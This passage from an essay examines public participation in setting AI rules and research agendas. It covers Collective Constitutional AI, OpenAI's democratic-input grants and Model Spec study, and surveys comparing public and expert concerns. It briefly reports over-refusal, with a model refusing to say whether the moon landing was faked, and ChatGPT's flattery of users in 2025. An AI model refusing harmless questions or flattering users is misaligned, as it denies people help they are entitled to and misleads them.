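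The American case fits the crowding-out argument less well. The administration that told NIST to drop misinformation, diversity and climate change was also unenthusiastic about AI safety. Meyer reports that JD Vance, the vice-president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The administration was already targeting the three subjects in its wider politics, which seems to explain the instruction to NIST better than fear of a runaway AI does.

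Testing whether work on catastrophic risks has taken resources from other subjects would require spending and staff numbers for each subject over several years, including the years before an institute or company took up those risks. The British institute publishes its total budget and a list of research areas. If it also published the number of staff in each area every year, outsiders could see whether cyber testing had grown through new money or by taking staff from the teams studying wellbeing and persuasion.

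## Experiments in asking the public

To check Peter Kyle's claim that the public expected the British institute to focus on security, a researcher would first have to decide what to ask people. The researcher could ask how a model should behave (for instance, whether it should offer an opinion on abortion), which harms worry people, or which questions researchers should pursue. The last option comes closest to letting the public set a research agenda.

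The same person may give different answers to these questions. A bookkeeper may worry most about losing her job, think that economists are already studying that, and want someone to find out whether chatbots give her father safe advice about his diabetes. Most experiments have asked only about a model's behaviour, probably because a developer can act on the answers by changing how it trains the model. Anthropic did ask 81,000 people what they feared, but they already used Claude. The EU also consulted about 1,000 stakeholders on its code, but they mostly represented organisations.

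### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that develops ways for the public to help govern AI, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

Anthropic was already training Claude with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two responses to a prompt, an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes similar responses more likely. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced their list with one from the public.

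A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match the sample by race because of limits in its records. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which reduced repetition. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

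The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted as irrelevant anything that this kind of training couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They would presumably have removed a demand that Anthropic pay its data labellers properly for the same reason.

Polis's software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of a group of 650 people agreed with a statement but only 40% of a group of 350 did, it would have the support of about 76% of all participants but score only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support.

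*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the scoring lets either group block a rule that the other likes. But the scoring protects only minorities large and united enough for the software to identify as a group. If 30 blind participants had voted like everyone else on most subjects, the other 972 could have outvoted them on a rule about screen readers.

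The researchers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

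- On BBQ, the public's model had a lower bias score in all nine social categories. This score is separate from the BBQ accuracy figure that companies often report.
- The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.
- Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.
- On questions from opinion polls, the public's model matched Americans' answers less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

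Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot and may not have wanted one that shared their politics, so the last result isn't a failure. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the models, but they found a small difference in harmlessness, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model the raters found less harmful.

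Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers still hadn't investigated whether models follow individual principles. The public's list evidently changed the model, but a participant couldn't have found out whether their own rule had worked.

In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026, it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

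### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI limited the programme to how models behave because it could test a model with the new rules. It acknowledged that this left out subjects such as AI's economic effects.

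OpenAI gave the teams a list of possible questions, although they could also write their own. One question on the list was when, if ever, AI assistants should offer emotional support. The company didn't publish a safety test for emotional reliance until more than two years later. But OpenAI said improving the methods mattered more than the answers, and the results wouldn't be binding.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the lessons from ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. The lessons were fairly discouraging. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing discussions because speech-recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog and other local languages. However,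 one team wrote guidelines on divisive subjects, including vaccines, that received more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to collect public views and use them in its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. The study was about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, but participants didn't read it. Each person saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their rankings. An OpenAI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec.

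People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The support this gives the Spec is limited because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about people's preferences, so the model might have agreed with the public almost as often without the Spec. Having the model rank the responses again with no document, or with a rival company's, would show how much the Spec contributed.

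OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes, which then went through its internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted, which mostly clarifies an existing rule. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content. It now explicitly allows such content for a broad audience whatever the topic, including a particular politician or party.

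Participants also favoured two larger changes, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI decided against allowing more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass political targeting. It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work. Both decisions are defensible. OpenAI points out that participants judged each response by itself, without considering effects such as emotional reliance. But the researchers designed the exercise that way and didn't ask participants afterwards whether the risks changed their minds.

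*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good responses to 986 prompts. Participants rated and wrote criteria, and the researchers supplied some of them. Many of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views.

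In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on the criteria predicted which of two new responses a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is modest, though no score can match everyone's preferences when people disagree. Another flaw in the original study, which Polis avoids, is that participants never saw the criteria others had written, so one person's good idea couldn't gain support.

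The public's role remained advisory in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on the company's staff can propose a change, a broad group drawn from different departments approves the final text, and public feedback is one of several inputs. OpenAI also released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec. These begin to fill the gap that Huang and colleagues had left, because outsiders now have some way to check whether the models follow any rule the public gets adopted.

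### Asking people what to study

The Collective Intelligence Project asks a wider range of questions in its Global Dialogues. Every other month, it surveys people around the world about their use of AI, their trust in it and its effects on their lives. The project's staff describe one round as a survey of 1,000 people from about 70 countries. For 2025, the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds and more than 10,000 people.

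The dialogues can reveal things that a company's records don't show. For example, 13.7% of participants said they knew someone who had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI. Participants could report on people who had stopped using a chatbot, and they relied on what they had noticed about their friends instead of what those friends had typed. Such experiences could still be rare. If each participant would have heard about one happening to any of 200 acquaintances, a rate of about 7 in 10,000 people would be enough to produce the 13.7% figure.

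The answers can also conflict with researchers' idea of what counts as a harm. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five people find a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. Some of them would presumably object to a safety test that treated all such attachment as a fault.

The project says Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI institutes used the findings to examine their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. Its review doesn't name a test that any of them added as a result. The project also chooses the questions, and it has ties to the industry. Google's charitable arm helps fund it, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among its partners.

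Its Weval platform gives participants more control by letting people who aren't programmers write the tests themselves. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the project worked with the organisation Factum and grassroots groups to ask chatbots practical civic questions. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. A voter in Colombo would notice this at once, but an American test of election misinformation might miss it because the answers needn't be false.

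In India, SimPPL used Weval to test advice on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, using questions reviewed by 20 medical professionals. In the United States, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in a chatbot. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% agreement across the political groups. The US participants, who had opposing views, discussed what political bias meant before anyone built the test, as Wallach and colleagues had recommended.

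The largest of these projects is Samiksha, which the Collective Intelligence Project runs in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for data work. It has collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, on health, farming, education and law, and over 100,000 human ratings of the answers. Paying participants makes it easier to take part for people who can't afford to volunteer. But Samiksha's workers appear mainly to supply questions and ratings on subjects the organisers chose, so payment doesn't necessarily give them authority over the tests.

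The Collective Intelligence Project planned to test chatbots' legal and agricultural advice in India in 2026, in partnership with Anthropic and Karya. A farmer can help discover that a chatbot recommends the wrong pesticide, but doesn't decide whether researchers should study pesticides, farm debt or the loss of agricultural jobs.

In British medicine, the James Lind Alliance uses a more direct method, bringing patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in those questions with the treatments in registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians had prioritised, but 86% of those in commercial trials. None of the exercises by Anthropic, OpenAI or the Collective Intelligence Project has produced a comparable list for AI. Users, former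 users, teachers and data labellers could draw one up in a few months, and anyone could then compare it with what companies publish.

### What worries people and what gets measured

Without such a list, opinion polls are the best guide to the public's priorities. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm as highly important, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

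Researchers have put a lot of effort into human control of AI. The EU's code makes companies assess the risk of losing it, and the British institute studies it. This gives some support to Kyle's claim about what the public expected, at least if the British public resembles the American one. The other two concerns, jobs and the environment, are covered less consistently. Economists study jobs, but Anthropic's usage data can't show who lost work, and the American institute's stated priorities don't include employment. By 2025, developers had almost stopped reporting on the environment.

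The poll asked what the government should do, not what researchers should study. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks may want a law or a pension and have no interest in more research on automation.

Comparing the public's concerns with those of specialists helps show what might be missing from an agenda that specialists set. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. The table gives the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned.

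| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI leading to job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The two groups agreed on bias and inaccuracy, for which researchers have many tests. They disagreed on jobs and human connection, which are effects on society that testing a model alone can't measure. This fits the idea that experts' priorities shape what gets measured, but experts might instead take a problem more seriously once it has a benchmark.

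A large gap between public and expert concern doesn't show that the public is right. Experts may worry less because they know a feared harm is unlikely, or because their own jobs seem safe. The Stanford-led experiment in giving up AI assistants suggests that the public's concern about human connection is reasonable, but the evidence on jobs is still mixed.

### Should the public have more say?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* argues that when a few people make decisions for everyone, they are bound to have blind spots. The Sri Lankan test supports this, as does DeepMind's admission that some stereotypes may be found only through local fieldwork. Fairness is another argument for asking the public, since people who have to live with a technology have a claim to influence it, even if experts would have reached the same decision without them.

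The samples have been too narrow to represent everyone. Huang and colleagues left out Americans who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. People who avoid AI can still lose work to it or have an employer use it to reject their job application. Better recruitment would help, but even a perfect random sample of 1,000 adults would probably contain hardly any data labellers. To learn about harms to small groups, an organisation has to go to those groups, as Weval and Samiksha try to do.

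Sponsors can also steer the results by choosing the questions. OpenAI selected the prompts, so its participants could say how a chatbot should discuss universal basic income but not whether OpenAI should study the workers who might need it. Starting with an open question would partly fix this, but the sponsor would still decide what counted as relevant. Someone outside the company should make that decision, or at least publish everything that was removed. OpenAI and Anthropic's partners have released much of their data, which lets others check part of the process.

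Experts are likely to be more useful for identifying a technology's risks before its release, and users afterwards. DeepMind's researchers described overreliance in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, which fits the criticism sometimes made that the public knows too little about new technology to identify its risks. But once people use a product, they can notice what its makers have missed, as ChatGPT's users did with its flattery in April 2025. For unfamiliar risks such as loss of control, participants need time to hear evidence and question specialists, which a 20-minute survey can't provide. Because opinions can shift quickly, organisers should also repeat the exercise before treating its results as settled.

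The hardest problem is that none of these companies has to act on what it hears. OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals warned of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people to look democratic but keeps all the power. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that OpenAI hoped public input would help it avoid the pitfalls that social media companies had faced. A company with that motive could still listen to the public, so its response to inconvenient answers matters more than its motive.

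Companies have good reason not to promise to adopt every popular rule, since a majority might support something dangerous or illegal. Promising to study a question is much safer. A company could agree in advance to pay for research on two of the public's ten questions, give outside researchers the data they need, and explain publicly why it rejected the other eight. It would still control how its model behaves, but would have to investigate some of the harms that worry people.
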